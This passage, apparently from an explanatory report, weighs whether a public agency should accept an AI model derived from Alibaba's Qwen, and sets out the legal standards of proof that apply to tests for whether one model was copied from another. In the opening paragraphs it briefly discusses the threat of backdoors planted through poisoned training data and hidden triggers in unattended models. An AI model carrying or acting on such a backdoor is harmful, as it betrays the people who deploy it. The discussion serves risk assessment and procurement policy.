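The best argument for accepting the model is that Alibaba can't read the agency's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Chang and colleagues argue that policies on data leaks and interrupted service should take account of hosting, updates and ownership, and that the publisher's country can be a needlessly broad substitute for these. American weights could also contain a backdoor, since an attacker anywhere might plant a few examples in the training data. A ban on models with Chinese ancestry would also put suppliers that disclose it at a disadvantage. NVIDIA, which names Qwen in its documentation, would lose the sale, while a supplier that didn't disclose the ancestry of its model might not.

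The second argument seems stronger for most uses. If the agency's staff use the model offline to help with mathematics and check its answers, a hidden trigger could do little harm. The first is stronger for a model that acts unattended on a sensitive network, where a single backdoor could be disastrous and a test that finds none is weak evidence of safety. In those cases it makes sense to exclude weights from an adversary's companies and any models derived from those weights. The agency should also ask which models generated the training data. Chang and colleagues suggest combining a bill of materials from the supplier with technical checks.

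### What each decision requires

A test result that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another. The table compares US legal standards for a single positive result from a test that catches 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models.

| Decision | Usual standard | Is one positive result enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Some reason for suspicion | Yes |
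| A private company's refusal to buy | None | Yes |
| A public agency's refusal to buy | Reasons that would survive a legal challenge | Perhaps, if its rules allow for doubt |
| Adding a company to the Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | Probably only with other evidence |
| A civil judgment | More likely than not | Depends on the other evidence |
| A criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | No |

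The civil case depends on how likely copying was before the test. If that probability was 1%, a positive result raises it to about 48%, just short of the civil standard of proof. If it was 10%, the result raises it to 91%. Even then, the plaintiff has proved only that the models are related and must still prove the breach or the improper means.

In US federal courts, the judge also decides whether a jury may hear the expert. Judges consider whether others have tested the method, whether experts accept it and what its known error rate is. The permutation test should do well on error rate, because a theorem gives its false-positive rate. A similarity score with a threshold chosen from a few dozen pairs would be much easier to challenge.

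In a civil case, though, the first test only has to make the accusation plausible enough for the case to proceed. The plaintiff can then demand the defendant's checkpoints, training data and logs, and run better tests on those. This helps much less against a foreign company that ignores the court.

Laws and contracts also have to assign the burden of proof. A buyer can reasonably require the supplier to prove where its weights came from, because the supplier has the checkpoints. A prosecutor would have much less reason to treat missing checkpoints as proof of theft, since many honest developers delete them. Criminal cases also require proof of what a particular person knew and intended, which no test of a model can supply. When a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, the evidence included records of files he had copied to a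 personal account.
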